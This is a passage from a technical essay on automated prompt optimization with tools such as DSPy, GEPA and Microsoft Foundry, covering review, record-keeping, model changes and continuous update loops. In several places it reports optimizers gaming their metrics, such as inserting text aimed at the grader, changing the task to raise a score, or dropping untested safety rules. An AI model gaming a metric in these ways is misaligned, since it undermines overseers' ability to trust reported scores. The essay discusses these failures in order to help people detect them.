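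Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Should I stop writing prompts manually in favor of automated tools?*, add that an optimizer can reduce known failures but can't discover new ones. People also change their criteria after reading outputs (criteria drift), so a metric written beforehand may be out of date. Husain and Shankar would use an optimizer only for the last improvements, after a team has built good evaluations. Their argument supports reading outputs at least as much as reading prompts, because a sensible prompt can still produce answers that users dislike.

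An optimized prompt is more like trained weights than compiled code, because a compiler must preserve the meaning of the source, whereas an optimizer may change the task whenever the change raises the score. Unlike weights, however, a prompt is readable, and a reviewer can read a page in a few minutes. In a 2025 talk summarized by AI Engineer, Madura noted that developers can still inspect generated prompts when something needs investigation, but waiting until then may be too late if the prompt contains a customer's name.

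### What a reader can catch

Breunig's example shows how an optimizer can change a definition. His program decides whether two records from different datasets describe the same place, and its starting prompt was one sentence. MIPROv2 raised the score of a very small model, Qwen 3 0.6B, from 60.7% to 82.0%. The new prompt includes a rule to answer "False" if either the name or the address differs significantly, even if the other matches exactly. Read literally, this rule rejects the pair of records Breunig used to illustrate the task, which describe one restaurant and have the same address but quite different names.

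The score may not have reflected this change. Breunig had collected pairs for labeling by searching for nearby places with similar names and addresses, so true matches with very different names may have been rare. The model might also ignore the rule, especially since MIPROv2 added worked examples to the prompt. A reader can't tell from the prompt whether it does, but can suggest collecting 50 true matches with different names and running both prompts on them. If the new prompt fails, the team can add such pairs to the training set and compile again, which is the remedy under the compiled-code view.

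Other faults are easier to recognize. Usernames and oddly specific details, like those Dropbox found, suggest that the prompt contains copied data. Warnings that an answer "will fail", or mentions of feedback and reference answers, suggest text aimed at the grader, like the block of scoring rules in Yang and Li's financial prompt.

A reviewer can spot a rule that conflicts with policy only if they know the policy. The rule to always give an answer helped Kassianik and colleagues on HotpotQA, but it would be wrong for a medical service that must admit uncertainty. Upsun's *Prompts are the new legacy code* describes a related fault at a cloud hosting company. An agent that looks for performance problems found one but didn't report it, because someone had added a narrow rule for an unrelated case and never removed it.

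Lost safety instructions are the hardest to notice, because nothing in the new prompt shows that they were removed. An optimizer can select a rewrite that drops a safety rule if no example tests that rule. The reviewer should therefore compare the new prompt with the one in production and check it against a list of required rules.

A reviewer who reads only the instructions can miss the entire change, so it is safer to read the complete request as the model receives it. In a forum post, *DSPy MIPRO optimized ReAct instruction did not improve*, a user printed an agent's instructions before and after optimization and found them identical, although the score had risen from about 30% to 50%. The user asked whether worked examples alone explained the gain. They may have, since MIPRO chooses worked examples as well as instructions.

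### Trivia that broke the answers

Agrawal and colleagues showed a limit of reviewing prompts by reading them. They ran GEPA in reverse, rewarding it for prompts that made GPT-5 Mini fail, provided that each prompt kept all the information needed for the task and didn't contradict it. They ran the search on problems from the AIME mathematics competitions of 2022 to 2024 and tested the result on the 30 problems from AIME 2025, with five attempts at each.

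The prompt with stray facts about honey and dolphins cut the score from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model copied the placeholder from the formatting rule. A careful reviewer would have deleted the trivia as clutter, but hardly anyone would have predicted a loss of 66 points. A reviewer who ranked the lines by how dangerous they looked would probably have put it near the bottom. Running the prompt on ten problems would have exposed the fault.

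Agrawal and colleagues attribute the drop to the combination of irrelevant details and a strict formatting rule. But GEPA had also changed the rule's wording from "in exactly the format" shown, in the clean prompt, to "exactly as" shown, in the harmful one, which is easier to take as an order to copy the placeholder. Separating the two possible causes would require a run with the irrelevant details and the original rule. The result is also an extreme case, since an optimizer that rewards correct answers would discard such a prompt.

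### Which edits went with gains and losses

Records of past optimization runs might show which kinds of lines a reviewer should question. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (Gong and Wen, May 2026) compares successive prompts from optimization runs on 11 benchmarks. The main analysis covers 2,095 pairs from DSPy's MIPROv2. GPT-4o rated 12 features of each prompt, such as clarity and the amount of irrelevant information. Gong and Wen separately searched the text for inserted phrases such as "make sure to".

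Optimizers don't make edits at random, so Gong and Wen reweighted the pairs. From the earlier prompt's length, its headroom and other known facts, they estimated the chance e that the next edit would have a given feature. If P is the share of all edits with that feature, the weights are

P / e for edits with the feature, and (1 − P) / (1 − e) for edits without it.

Edits that were unlikely in their circumstances count for more, which makes the two groups more comparable. The result is the weighted average gain of the first group minus that of the second. Four differences remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons:

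| Edit | Type of task | Difference in gain |
|---|---|---|
| More redundant or irrelevant information | Sequential, such as joining the last letters of words | −6.0 points |
| More prompting to monitor its own reasoning | Sequential | +6.2 points |
| Added reminders such as "ensure" or "do not" | Math | −10.3 points |
| Added requests to be brief or simple | Logic | −8.3 points |

The math result depends heavily on one benchmark. Before adjustment, reminders were associated with a loss of 27.7 points on MultiArith but only 1.9 on GSM8K. Accuracy on the math tasks also started at about 97%, so it had far more room to fall than to rise. The evidence about irrelevant information is inconsistent. Gong and Wen use word count as a rough proxy for it, but a higher word count was associated with a gain of 9.7 points on sequential tasks.

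Even consistent results couldn't establish the cause. An optimizer often adds reminders after a failure, so the prompts that receive them may already be performing poorly. Reweighting corrects only for what the researchers measured, which didn't include the search's earlier history. Optimizers also make several changes at once. In 24% of the pairs, reminders appeared alongside phrases about reasoning, so either might explain the result.

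An experiment would run one prompt with and without the reminder on the same examples. Until someone does that for a given task, the table is best used to decide which lines to test first. Many of these lines look harmless, such as a reminder in the data that told the model to explain its reasoning clearly even when the problem didn't need a detailed breakdown.

### Tracing a line to the failures behind it

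A reviewer who doesn't understand a line can look up where it came from. GEPA records the parent of each candidate, which makes the search fairly mechanical:

1. Follow the parents from the final prompt back to the starting prompt.
2. Compare each version with its parent to find where the line first appears.
3. Read the training examples, traces and feedback that the reflecting model had when it wrote that version.
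4. Run the versions before and after the change on similar examples.

With GEPA's usual setting, each revision draws on only three training examples, so step 3 is short. The team has to save this material during the run. DSPy can keep every proposal with its scores, and GEPA lets developers attach a callback, a function that runs at each step and can log more. Agrawal and colleagues published one such history for PUPA, the privacy task, noting what each revision added between the starting prompt and the winning prompt.

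GEPA's developers claim, in documentation on Mintlify, that these records show why each prompt changed. The records show what the reflecting model inferred from the failures it was given, and that inference can be wrong, as with the false rule in Melcer and colleagues' prompt for liar puzzles.

A reviewer can also start from a line in the prompt and look for failures it may cause. Willison (2026) had Claude Fable 5 use DSPy to examine the system prompt of Datasette Agent, which answers questions by querying a database. The prompt advised the agent not to look up a table's description if it already had the information. But the agent had only the table names, and in the traces it guessed column names, got errors and tried again. The advice sounds reasonable, and a reviewer who read only the prompt would probably have approved it.

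### Removing a section and retesting

Tracing a line suggests what it was for. To find out whether it still has an effect, a reviewer can delete it and run the validation examples again. For a prompt with eight sections and a validation set of 100 examples, removing one section at a time and running each example three times takes 2,400 runs, plus 300 for the full prompt.

Two sections that state the same rule may each look useless when removed alone, so the team also has to test the shortened prompt as a whole on held-out examples before release. Rules for rare events are a bigger problem. Deleting a ban on revealing medical records won't change the score if no test example asks for them. Such a rule should stay because the policy requires it, and the team should write examples that trigger it.

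Upsun cut much more from its code review agent, deleting about 80% of the system prompt and all four sub-agents. Anthropic had already cut more than 80% of the system prompt of Claude Code, its coding agent, for newer models without lowering its coding scores. Upsun's engineers tested their version on 25 hand-written cases, mainly with Claude Opus 5, and found no change in quality. The cost of a full test pass fell from about $20 to $7, and reviews finished about 25% faster. Some of the savings must have come from dropping the sub-agents, which had each read the same files separately.

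At first the shorter prompt failed some cases that the old one had passed. The engineers decided that five of these failures were false alarms, because the old prompt had passed those cases only because a phrase in it happened to match them. Such phrases had built up unintentionally over several months, as people asked a model to fix each failed test and accepted fixes that sounded general. An optimizer does much the same thing, and its prompts can collect them in an afternoon.

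The engineers removed the five cases from the set. They may have been right, but dropping tests that a new prompt fails always makes that prompt look better. Replacing them with new cases of the same kind and running both prompts on them would have been more convincing. The set is also so small that a prompt could pass all 25 cases and still have a true failure rate as high as about 12%.

Upsun also found that a model asked to make a prompt shorter and more general usually adds another special case instead. Reviewers who want a shorter prompt may have to delete the text themselves.

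### Reasons and size limits

Upsun's engineers complain that prompts accumulate rules whose purpose nobody remembers. A team can prevent this by requiring a stated reason for each rule, such as a policy it implements or a test in which deleting it lowered the score. A person should approve the reason, because a language model can write a plausible one for almost any sentence. The rules in Dropbox's library of one-line rules had such reasons from the start.

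This much scrutiny is practical only if the prompt is short. *Optimizing GEPA for production* (Wang, 2026) describes how Decagon, which makes customer service agents, used GEPA to write the prompt for a model that checks conversations. Without a length limit, the prompts exceeded 5,000 characters and filled up with edge cases. Using 500 examples instead of 50 made the prompts 75% longer and 2% less accurate.

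Roy Wang (a different Wang from the one who measured evaluation noise) then instructed the reflecting model to stay under 1,500 characters. The prompts shrank to about 1,000 characters, or roughly 170 words, and performance fell by 0.8%. With a 500-character limit, it fell by 3%. A small loss on held-out examples doesn't support Wang's claim that the 1,500-character limit also helps prompts generalize. A stronger argument for the limit is that a reviewer can question every sentence of a 170-word prompt.

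A length limit doesn't stop GEPA from rewriting all 170 words at once, so a team that wants to compare versions easily also needs a limit on the number of edits, like SkillOpt's.

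## Recording, pinning and withdrawing a generated prompt

After a generated prompt goes live, someone may need to explain a line in it, rebuild it for another model or withdraw it. The prompt has no author to ask, so anything the team doesn't save during the optimizer run may be lost.

Abbas, Mazeh and colleagues (2026), in *U4RASD at KnowledgeGraphEval-2026*, describe a small loss of this kind. Their systems identify how two names in an Arabic sentence are related, for example as employee and employer. In a side experiment, they ran GEPA with 506 training and 196 validation examples, and the best prompt got 54.1% of the validation examples right. They had not recorded the starting prompt's score on the validation examples, so they claimed no improvement and kept their official system. Their paper reports 47.1% for a base prompt, but on a different set of 1,687 examples, so the two scores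 can't be compared directly.

GEPA normally begins by scoring the starting prompt, so the run probably produced the missing score. It's unlikely to have changed their choice of system, since one of their fine-tuned models scored about 70% on the larger set.

### What to save

A full record has about ten entries:

| Entry | What it is for |
|---|---|
| The final text, plus one complete request as the model receives it | Restoring the prompt, and checking that production uses it |
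| The starting prompt and its scores | Measuring the gain, and starting a new run from the same place |
| The optimizer's version and settings | Repeating the run, and explaining limits such as a cap on length |
| The random seed | Repeating the optimizer's own random choices |
| The reflection model | Knowing which model wrote the text |
| The target model's exact version, provider and temperature | Knowing which setup the test results apply to |
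| The versions of the training, validation and held-out sets | Checking for leaks, and finding affected prompts when an example turns out to be wrong |
| The metric's code, including any judge's model and prompt | Finding out what the optimizer rewarded, and whether old and new scores are comparable |
| Every candidate, with its parent and scores | Tracing a line to the failures behind it |
| The held-out result, the approver and the date | Justifying the release, and knowing whom to ask about it |

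Much of this is not saved by default. DSPy keeps GEPA's candidates, parents and scores only if the developer turns on the track_stats option. MLflow, a platform for tracking and packaging machine learning models, can also log DSPy's optimizers, but its *DSPy Optimizer Autologging* lists the logging of compiles and evaluations as off by default. The most detailed log, described in GEPA's *Experiment Tracking with WandB and MLflow*, has a row for every call to the reflection model, with the full prompt, the raw reply and whether GEPA accepted the revision.

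The record should include the settings that the run actually used, not only a copy of the code, because some settings come from outside the code. If the developer doesn't name a reflection model, DSPy uses whichever model is configured globally, and if there is no validation set, it uses the training set.

Dsxir, the Elixir library, stores the optimizer, the score and a hash of the training set inside the saved file. The hash, a short fingerprint of the data, can show that the training set has changed but can't restore the old version, so the team also needs to keep the data itself. That data contains the same customer text as the examples, so it needs the same access limits and deletion dates.

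### How DSPy and MLflow save a program

DSPy's *Saving a program and reloading it* recommends saving a compiled program, for most purposes, as a JSON file containing the instructions, the demonstrations and a description of the input and output fields. People can read the file and compare it with earlier versions. To restore the program, a developer rebuilds it in code and loads the file into it. The other option saves the code as well, which helps a team that doesn't have the original code. Loading that version can run arbitrary Python code, so DSPy requires explicit permission.

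DSPy's guides conflict on whether the JSON file records the model. The *Tutorial* on saving and loading includes the model in the saved state, while the other guide says that the file leaves out the provider and the temperature. They differ because DSPy's source code saves a model in the file only if the developer attached one to that particular module. DSPy's own examples set one model for the whole program, which leaves the entry empty. Someone could load such a file and run the prompt on a model that nobody has tested it with, without any warning from DSPy.

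DSPy warns when the software versions differ from those recorded in the file. Since version 3.0, it also guarantees that saved programs will load in later releases with the same major version number. However, the model could still receive different text from the same file if an upgrade changes the adapter, the component that combines the saved instructions, the demonstrations and the user's input. Comparing one complete request before and after each upgrade would reveal this.

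DSPy's *Tutorial* on deployment recommends MLflow for packaged deployments with version management. The log_model command stores the program with its software versions and its input and output formats. MLflow also saves DSPy's global settings, which can include the model, but removes API keys. If the developer supplies a registered name, each save creates a new version under that name. The command that starts the server takes a run's identifier, which pins production to one saved program.

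By default, MLflow stores the program in a binary format that people can't easily read, so the JSON file is worth keeping too. Pinning the program doesn't pin the model if the saved model name is an alias that the provider can point at a newer version.

### Restoring the text or repeating the run

Loading a saved prompt restores it exactly, but repeating the run that produced it may give a different and sometimes much worse prompt. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Does GEPA Merge Help?*, ran GEPA without its Merge step on five tasks, mostly with three seeds each. Held-out scores on HotpotQA, a set of multi-step questions, had a standard deviation of 4.0 points with each of two models. The standard deviation was about five points on MuSiQue, which also has multi-step questions, but only 0.8 on IFBench with GPT-4.1 Mini. With a standard deviation of 4.0, two runs would differ by about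 4.5 points on average, though three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread.

Three of Zhao and colleagues' runs with Merge turned on scored at least 20 points lower than the run without it. When they repeated some of these with other seeds, the large losses disappeared.

Saving the seed helps reproduce only the optimizer's own random choices, such as which training examples to use. Yang and Li's component search produced byte-identical prompts from the same seed through two providers, because it only chose among preset parts and the candidates happened to rank the same way each time. A reflection model writes GEPA's text, and that model may word a revision differently on each call and may no longer be available a year later.

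A team should therefore treat the saved text as the only way to recover a prompt, and treat prompts from a repeated run as new candidates that need the full test. GEPA resumes an earlier run if its output directory already contains one, so a fresh run needs a new directory.

### When the service changes

A pinned prompt can still perform worse over time, because the provider controls the model that runs it. Yang and Li found that a gateway had silently switched to another model, which affected five of their test conditions. They also found that a service sold as a separate frontier model was qwen3.8-flash under another name. They then had their software compare the model name in every response with the expected one and stop on a mismatch, which caught three more switches.

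Checking the model's name works only if the service reports it correctly. A provider could send a tenth of the requests to a cheaper model and still report the advertised one. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* calls this dilution and says it can result from misconfiguration as well as cost cutting or deception.

 

Earlier measurements cited in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) had found silent downgrades and billing discrepancies at such services.

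Detecting dilution, where a service uses a substitute model for some answers, requires statistics over many responses because no single response can reveal it. *API-TAIL* (2026) looks for answers that would be unusual for the claimed model at any temperature. When the substitute produced 10% of the answers, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. On 26 services that made no substitutions, its false alarm rate was at most 6.9%.

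Quality can also drop for a day or two and then recover. The score of Yang and Li's unchanged prompt fell from .87 to .65 in two days. About 80 of the 190 questions changed outcome, 74 of them for the worse, whereas chance would have produced a more even split. Scores from repeat runs in unaffected periods had differed by only .0127.

If such a drop happened the day after a team released a new prompt, an automatic rollback would remove a good prompt without fixing the problem. To avoid this, the team can keep a fixed set of examples and run both the new prompt and the previous one on it when an alarm goes off. Suppose the new prompt scored 75% and the old one 70% at release. If they now score 60% and 55%, the service is the likely cause and a rollback would make things worse. If they now score 60% and 70%, the team should roll back, even if a change in the model caused the drop, because the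 old prompt now works better.

The alarm's threshold also needs to allow for variation between days. In Yang and Li's tests, repeated scores varied by about .007 within a day but by .028 between days, so a threshold based on same-day repeats would set off the alarm far too often.

When the service is at fault, the team can switch providers, move to another tested model or wait. Rejecting every response with the wrong model name protects quality but causes requests to fail during an outage. A team that wants to accept a fallback model should test the prompt on it beforehand.

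### Keep, retest or recompile after a model change

Teams also change models deliberately, often because a provider retires the old one. Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026) report in *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* that this happens about every 12 months at Verint, a customer service software company. One of Verint's systems answers questions in 5.3 million chats a month and ran on Claude 3 Haiku. The researchers tried the system's existing prompt on possible replacements, adding formatting examples for Qwen3-32B. Two models couldn't reliably produce the required format. Of the other ten setups, seven gave more correct answers than the old model on both test sets.

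Casey and colleagues then used MIPROv2 to write two new prompts for one of the replacements, Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. The new prompts raised correctness by 6.6 and 8.0 points over the existing prompt on an internal test set. On HotpotQA, the source of the training examples, correctness fell by 2.2 and 0.5 points, which could be due to chance. The new prompts also made the model answer "I don't know" at least three times as often on the internal set. Casey and colleagues concluded that the existing prompt carried over surprisingly well.

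Moving a generated prompt to a different model can improve or worsen results. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) tested 49 such moves on chess puzzles. Accuracy rose in 31, fell in 16 and stayed the same in two. The prompt with the largest gain on the model it was optimized for lowered accuracy on five others. *APO-DD* (2026), a study of untangling overlapping conversations, found that some prompts optimized for Qwen3.5-9B did worse than the starting prompt on Gemma-4-12B.

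GEPA's developers advise rerunning the optimizer for each new model, and Dropbox gained from doing so. But given Verint's results, it makes sense to first test the current prompt, the starting prompt and the last human-written one on the new model with the same held-out examples. The team can keep the current prompt if it still meets the release standard and clearly beats the simpler ones. If a simpler prompt does as well, the team should switch to it. Rerunning the optimizer is worthwhile if none of the prompts is good enough and the failures look like ones a prompt could fix.

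A new compile should usually start from the original prompt. *ESPO* (2026), which presents a rival optimizer, reports that when GEPA starts from a good prompt, it keeps adding minor rules while accuracy stagnates. Hu and Tang also found only small real gains when they restarted GEPA from its own best prompt.

### Choosing a replacement

A team that withdraws a generated prompt has three possible replacements:

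- **The previous generated prompt** is usually the quickest choice, because it recently worked on the same traffic. But it may share the fault if both prompts came from the same bad examples or the same flawed metric.
- **The last human-written prompt** is safer when the optimizer's data or metric is under suspicion. It may be out of date, so the team should include it in each release test and update it when policies or tools change.
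- **A fresh run** is too slow and unpredictable for an emergency. It is useful after the team has restored an older prompt and corrected whatever caused the fault.

The older prompt may also depend on an older model or output format. If the current code expects a field that the old prompt doesn't request, restoring the text alone will break the product. The team should save the prompt, model version, settings and code as one release, and practice restoring it.

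### Making a hand-fix last

Sometimes the fault is in one sentence, and the quickest repair is to edit it by hand. The edited prompt needs its own version number and test, because the earlier held-out result applies only to the old text. The next compile will also discard the edit if it begins from the original starting prompt. Even if it begins from the edited prompt, the edit may be lost, because GEPA may rewrite the sentence and DSPy replaces the program's instructions with those of the winning candidate.

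The fix will last only if the team puts it somewhere that affects the next run. If the bank from the earlier example adds a sentence telling customers with stolen cards to call a hotline, it can also add several stolen-card requests to the training and validation sets and have the metric check for the hotline. Prompts that keep the instruction, or have one that works as well, should then score higher on those requests. But one request in a validation set of 100 is worth only one point, which a candidate could make up on other requests. If the rule is essential, the bank should reject any candidate that fails the stolen-card cases, or keep the rule in text that the optimizer can't edit.

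Telling the optimizer to respect the rule is weaker protection. In *APO-DD*, the instructions told the optimizer to change only how the prompt presented the conversation, but it added task instructions to that part anyway. When DSPy optimizes a larger program, it skips any sub-module already marked as compiled. This protects the whole module, including any manual fix, but the module also gets no improvements from the new run.

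## Optimizing once and reviewing, or optimizing continuously

A prompt can go out of date even if nobody edits it, because users' requests, company policies and the facts behind the answers keep changing. Microsoft's *Build regression testing pipelines to detect agent drift* describes this gradual drift as a small daily loss that adds up, and lists sampling production traffic as the way to detect it. In response, a team can have a person start an optimizer run when one seems necessary and review the result, schedule a loop that runs the optimizer and proposes changes for approval, or let a live loop update the production prompt by itself.

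### A compile that a person starts

Most DSPy users work this way, and so do users of Agent Optimizer, a tool in Microsoft's Foundry platform. According to Microsoft's *Agent optimizer in Foundry Agent Service overview (preview)*, a developer goes through six steps:

1. Pick the version of the agent to improve.
2. Choose a dataset of representative tasks, which can come from production traces.
3. Choose the evaluators that will score the outputs.
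4. Choose what the optimizer may change, such as the instructions, the tool descriptions or the model, and start the run.
5. Compare each candidate's scores with the current version's, and read the text before and after.
6. Promote one candidate to a new version, or apply it and redeploy.

Production stays the same until step 6. Microsoft's *The agent optimization loop and how we built it in Foundry* argues for the loop using the example of an agent that approves business trips. The agent approved a $4,800 trip without a vice president's consent because it never checked the department's budget. The developer added a rule about costs, and the agent began escalating every emergency trip. A different wording fixed the emergencies but broke two other scenarios. An optimizer can score each wording on all the scenarios at once, and the winning prompt in the example sends any trip above $3,000 to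 a vice president.

Microsoft's engineers still want a person to approve the result, because they have seen candidate prompts pass the evaluation but do worse on inputs outside it. A reviewer can't foresee all such failures by reading the prompt, but can notice that the test set contains no emergency trips, a gap that can't be detected from the scores.

The engineers also keep production feedback away from the optimizer. Complaints and corrections go to the developer, who decides whether to add test cases or change an evaluator before the next run. This protects the prompt from misleading feedback, but it takes staff time, and the prompt isn't updated if nobody has time to start a run. Microsoft warns that improving agents by hand becomes unworkable for a team with 10 or 20 agents.

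### A scheduled loop that proposes changes

Microsoft described a more automatic workflow on 6 November 2026 in *Improve production agents with closed-loop evaluations in Microsoft Foundry*. It has eight stages:

1. **Alert.** Foundry scores live traffic for quality, tool use, speed and cost. A drop in quality starts a cycle, and so can a schedule or a newly approved model.
2. **Triage.** The team checks whether a change to the agent could fix the problem.
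3. **Sampled traces.** The workflow collects recent conversations into a dataset, with private content redacted by default.
4. **Human labels.** People review what the right outcome would have been.
5. **Optimizer.** Agent Optimizer searches for better instructions, skills, tool descriptions and models, using separate training and validation sets.
6. **Pull request.** The release software applies the chosen candidate and opens a pull request, a proposed change that an engineer can read and reject.
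7. **Held-out regression suite.** The candidate must pass tests that the optimizer did not use.
8. **Promotion.** The new version goes live and becomes the baseline for the next cycle.

Triage may be the most valuable of these stages, because scores commonly fall for reasons unrelated to the prompt, such as a tool outage, new kinds of user requests, or a change to the grader. If the optimizer ran during an outage, it could fill the prompt with workarounds for a fault that engineers will repair the next day.

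The team also sets the goal before the run. If the goal is better quality, the candidate must improve scores in the failing categories without lowering them in the others. If the goal is lower cost, the candidate must stay above a minimum quality. In both cases, the candidate must pass every critical safety and business check.

Foundry's sampling filters out repetitive messages to get a varied dataset, so common requests are rarer in the dataset than in real traffic. If 40% of customers ask about refunds in similar words, refunds might make up only a few percent of the examples. The average score then no longer estimates how often the agent succeeds in production, which requires a separate random sample. Microsoft's instructions for building datasets from traces suggest using the last day or the last seven days, and either range could miss the billing questions that arrive at the end of the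 month.

The team still has to supply the labels, a safe environment for testing tools, the release rules and the code that sends some sessions to the new version. The regression suite also needs to be large. Microsoft's guide to drift uses 400 cases, including 20 to 30 easy ones that should always pass. If 15% of results change between pass and fail from one version to the next, a paired test on 400 examples has a margin of error of almost four points, so it could easily miss a two-point loss.

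Microsoft's *Turn Agent Insights into Improvements*, from 23 November, describes a related feature that starts from recurring failures. Software finds a pattern in the traces, such as an agent changing orders before checking whether they are eligible. After a developer confirms the problem, Foundry turns the recorded conversations into scenarios for a simulated user and first runs the unchanged agent on them. Some failures don't happen again, and those are not counted as improvements from the optimizer. Without this step, almost any candidate would seem to help, since every example was chosen because the agent had failed on it once.

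If there are too few conversations for separate training and validation sets, Foundry uses one set for both and reports that it did so. Microsoft warns that results from a shared set are not evidence that the change will work on new conversations. It also warns that test runs call the agent's real tools. An agent that handles refunds could issue real ones during optimization even if the team rejects every candidate, so the tests need accounts that can't affect customers.

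InfoQ's *Microsoft Foundry Adds an Optimization Loop for Production Agents* (2026) lists the optimizer as still in preview in November, and Microsoft's August documentation advises against using it for production workloads. The optimizer doesn't answer users itself, so the main risk is that a team builds its release process around a tool that may change.

The best evidence that repeated cycles help comes from Ash, a mental-health chatbot. Its developer, Slingshot AI, improves the prompt with *SAGE*, the optimizer whose candidates go through clinical review and a short live test. SAGE writes each cycle's candidates from the latest conversations. Over eight cycles, the share of users who came back the next day rose by an estimated 13.2% relative to its starting level. Only two cycles produced a statistically significant gain on their own. Another cycle produced no improvement, and the team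 kept the existing prompt.

### A loop that updates the live prompt

Tane (2026) argues in *Self-improving software is inevitable* that people have become the bottleneck, because AI agents now write most software and can release it within minutes, while someone still has to read the logs, tickets and reviews and pass the lessons back to the agents. He expects applications to read these signals, change themselves and check whether the change worked.

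ACE is a well-known method for doing this with prompts, designed for both one-time compiles and live updates (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025, *Agentic Context Engineering*). It stores its advice as a list of short items, each with an identifier and counts of how often it helped or harmed. One model call attempts a task and notes which items were useful or misleading. A second extracts lessons from the attempt, and a third turns them into new or revised items. Ordinary code then merges these into the list and removes near-duplicates. In live use, ACE answers each request using the current list, then updates it.

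Zhang and colleagues chose the list format in response to a failure they call context collapse. They observed it in an earlier method, Dynamic Cheatsheet, in which a model rewrites all its accumulated notes after each task. On AppWorld, a benchmark where agents carry out tasks in simulated apps, the notes reached 18,282 tokens at step 60, and accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step the model condensed them to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent scored without notes.

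This is a single case, but it shows what can go wrong when a rewrite reaches users unchecked. In production, the next request would have used the 122-token version. A person would have spotted the change at once, and a line of code that rejects any update deleting more than, say, a fifth of the text would have blocked it. ACE's small edits make such a loss unlikely, though the list can still fill up with bad advice.

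Zhang and colleagues' results can also be used to compare compiling a prompt once with updating it live. The table gives percentage scores with DeepSeek-V3.1. FiNER and Formula test financial analysis, and the AppWorld figure is an average of four measures.

| How ACE ran | AppWorld | FiNER | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 42.4 | 70.7 | 67.5 |
| Compiled once, with correct answers | 59.4 | 78.3 | 85.5 |
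| Compiled once, without them | 57.2 | 71.1 | 83.0 |
| Updated live, with correct answers | – | 76.7 | 76.5 |
| Updated live, without them | 56.1 | 67.3 | 78.5 |

Compiling once did better in every matching pair. The comparison is somewhat unfair to live updating, which was scored from its first task, before it had learned anything, while compiling could go over separate training examples up to five times. The tasks also didn't change over time, and keeping up with change is the main reason to update live. Still, the results suggest there is little reason to update live when the task is stable. The two approaches can also be combined, and live updating that started from a compiled list scored 59.5% on AppWorld.

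The correct answers mattered more on some tasks than on others. On AppWorld, ACE could learn without them because it could check whether its code had run. FiNER offers no such signal, and live updating without answers scored 3.4 points lower there than no adaptation. Zhang and colleagues conclude that misleading signals can pollute the list when reliable feedback is missing.

A system at eBay comes closer to continuous optimization in a business. *Hierarchical Online Prompt Mutation with Dual-Loop Feedback for Guardrailed Evidence Document Generation* (Agaram Sundar and Morabia, 2026) describes how it writes summaries of the evidence in disputes between buyers and sellers. Software chooses a prompt version for each case, favoring versions that have done well on similar cases. Fixed rules and an LLM judge check each document, and people review flagged documents and a sample of the rest. When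 a document fails a check, the system looks up which part of the prompt governs that kind of error and edits only that part. The new version must pass automatic checks before the system can use it for cases.

The paper describes no step where a person approves a new version. People grade the documents, and their grades influence which prompts the system keeps. The system limits the risk by allowing edits in only nine categories, such as not confusing the buyer with the seller, and it logs the failure that led to each edit.

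Agaram Sundar and Morabia compared seven versions of the system on the same 600 production cases. The full system won 45.7%, compared with 34.7% for a fixed prompt and 37.2% for a prompt that people revised by hand. A version that learned only from human reviewers won 42.2%, and one that learned only from the judge won 41.3%. They describe the outcomes as observed, not simulated, but a real dispute is normally decided once, so it is unclear how seven documents for one case could each have an outcome. They acknowledge that they have yet to run a randomized live test.

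*Closing the Auto-Research Loop* (2026) suggests when automated optimization can safely run without human approval at each step. It describes AI agents that improved a search-ranking model, rather than a prompt, without such approval. This worked because a single score, which both people and software could verify, determined whether to keep or revert each change. The finished model still went through the platform's normal release process, including a live test.

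### What user feedback leaves out

Experts can't label every conversation, so continuous optimization usually depends on feedback from users, such as clicks, which are quick and plentiful. *AIGQ* (2026) describes a system that suggests searches on the home page of Taobao, a Chinese shopping site, and retrains its model every day on which suggestions people clicked. In a ten-day live test, the daily updates raised the click rate. But the model was trained to get clicks, so a higher click rate can't show whether the suggestions became more useful or only more tempting.

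Ash has the same difficulty, with higher stakes. Its developers use next-day return because the software can log it automatically, whereas few users keep filling in clinical questionnaires. They cite research in which people who used Ash more also improved more on a depression questionnaire. That doesn't establish that a prompt that brings people back also helps them, because people could also return because the chatbot flatters them or makes them dependent. The developers reduce this risk by excluding any candidate prompt that does worse on their tests for safety or sycophancy (excessive agreement).

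Ratings also come from only some users, often those who are delighted or angry, and a simple rating can leave out what the user had to say. Even eBay's paid reviewers marked a specific issue from a list in only about 10% of reviews, but wrote detailed comments in about 75%. An optimizer that used only the marked issues would have missed most of the explanations.

Some feedback comes from testing and reviewing the work itself. *How to build a software factory that tests its own prompts* (Bennett, 2026) describes a pipeline Bennett built, in which agents turn bug reports and feature requests into released code. Automated tests and reviewers check each change, and some changes are later undone. Teams usually discard these results, but Bennett uses them to test new prompts before they go live. A failed test is harder to misread than the absence of a click, although a change that passes can still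 be poor.

All these signals are incomplete in the same way, because they come only from people who used the system with the current prompt. If the prompt makes a travel assistant refuse questions about visas, users stop asking them, and the optimizer no longer sees any visa failures to fix. Users who leave after a bad first conversation also stop producing traces, so later traces come mostly from people whom the current prompt suits.

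Old logs also can't show how users would have reacted to a different answer. Microsoft's simulated user partly fills this gap, to the extent that it behaves like real people. Giving the new prompt to a random share of users is more reliable but takes a lot of traffic. If 70% of conversations succeed, an 80% chance of detecting a two-point gain requires about 8,200 conversations with each prompt. A service with 1,000 measured conversations a day would need 16 days if it split them evenly, and almost three months if it gave the new prompt only 5% of them. A loop that changes the prompt every day would therefore make changes faster than such a service could tell whether they help.

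### How a held-out set wears out

Each time a team uses a held-out set to decide on a release, the set becomes a less independent test, because prompts that happen to suit its examples are more likely to pass.

Suppose a team tests one new prompt a month on the same 400 examples and releases any that beats the current one. Even if all the prompts are equally good, with 15% churn and independent errors the score on those examples will rise by about 2.3 points over a year, or about 3.1 points with weekly tests. A stricter release test would slow the rise. The problem is worse if engineers also read the failures and add similar cases to the training set.

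Ash's results show a similar inflation from repeated selection, even though every cycle tested the candidates on new conversations. The winners' measured gains add up to a rise of 29.4%, more than twice the corrected estimate, because the winner's curse inflates each gain. Return rates across the whole product rose by 13.7% over the same period, which fits the corrected estimate, but other changes to the app may have contributed.

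A team can limit the wear in several ways. It can replace part of the set every quarter with recent, newly labeled examples and move the old ones into the training set. It can tell engineers only whether a candidate passed, not which examples it failed. It can also keep a second set, opened once or twice a year, to compare the current prompt directly with the one from a year ago instead of adding up a series of gains that may have been due to chance.

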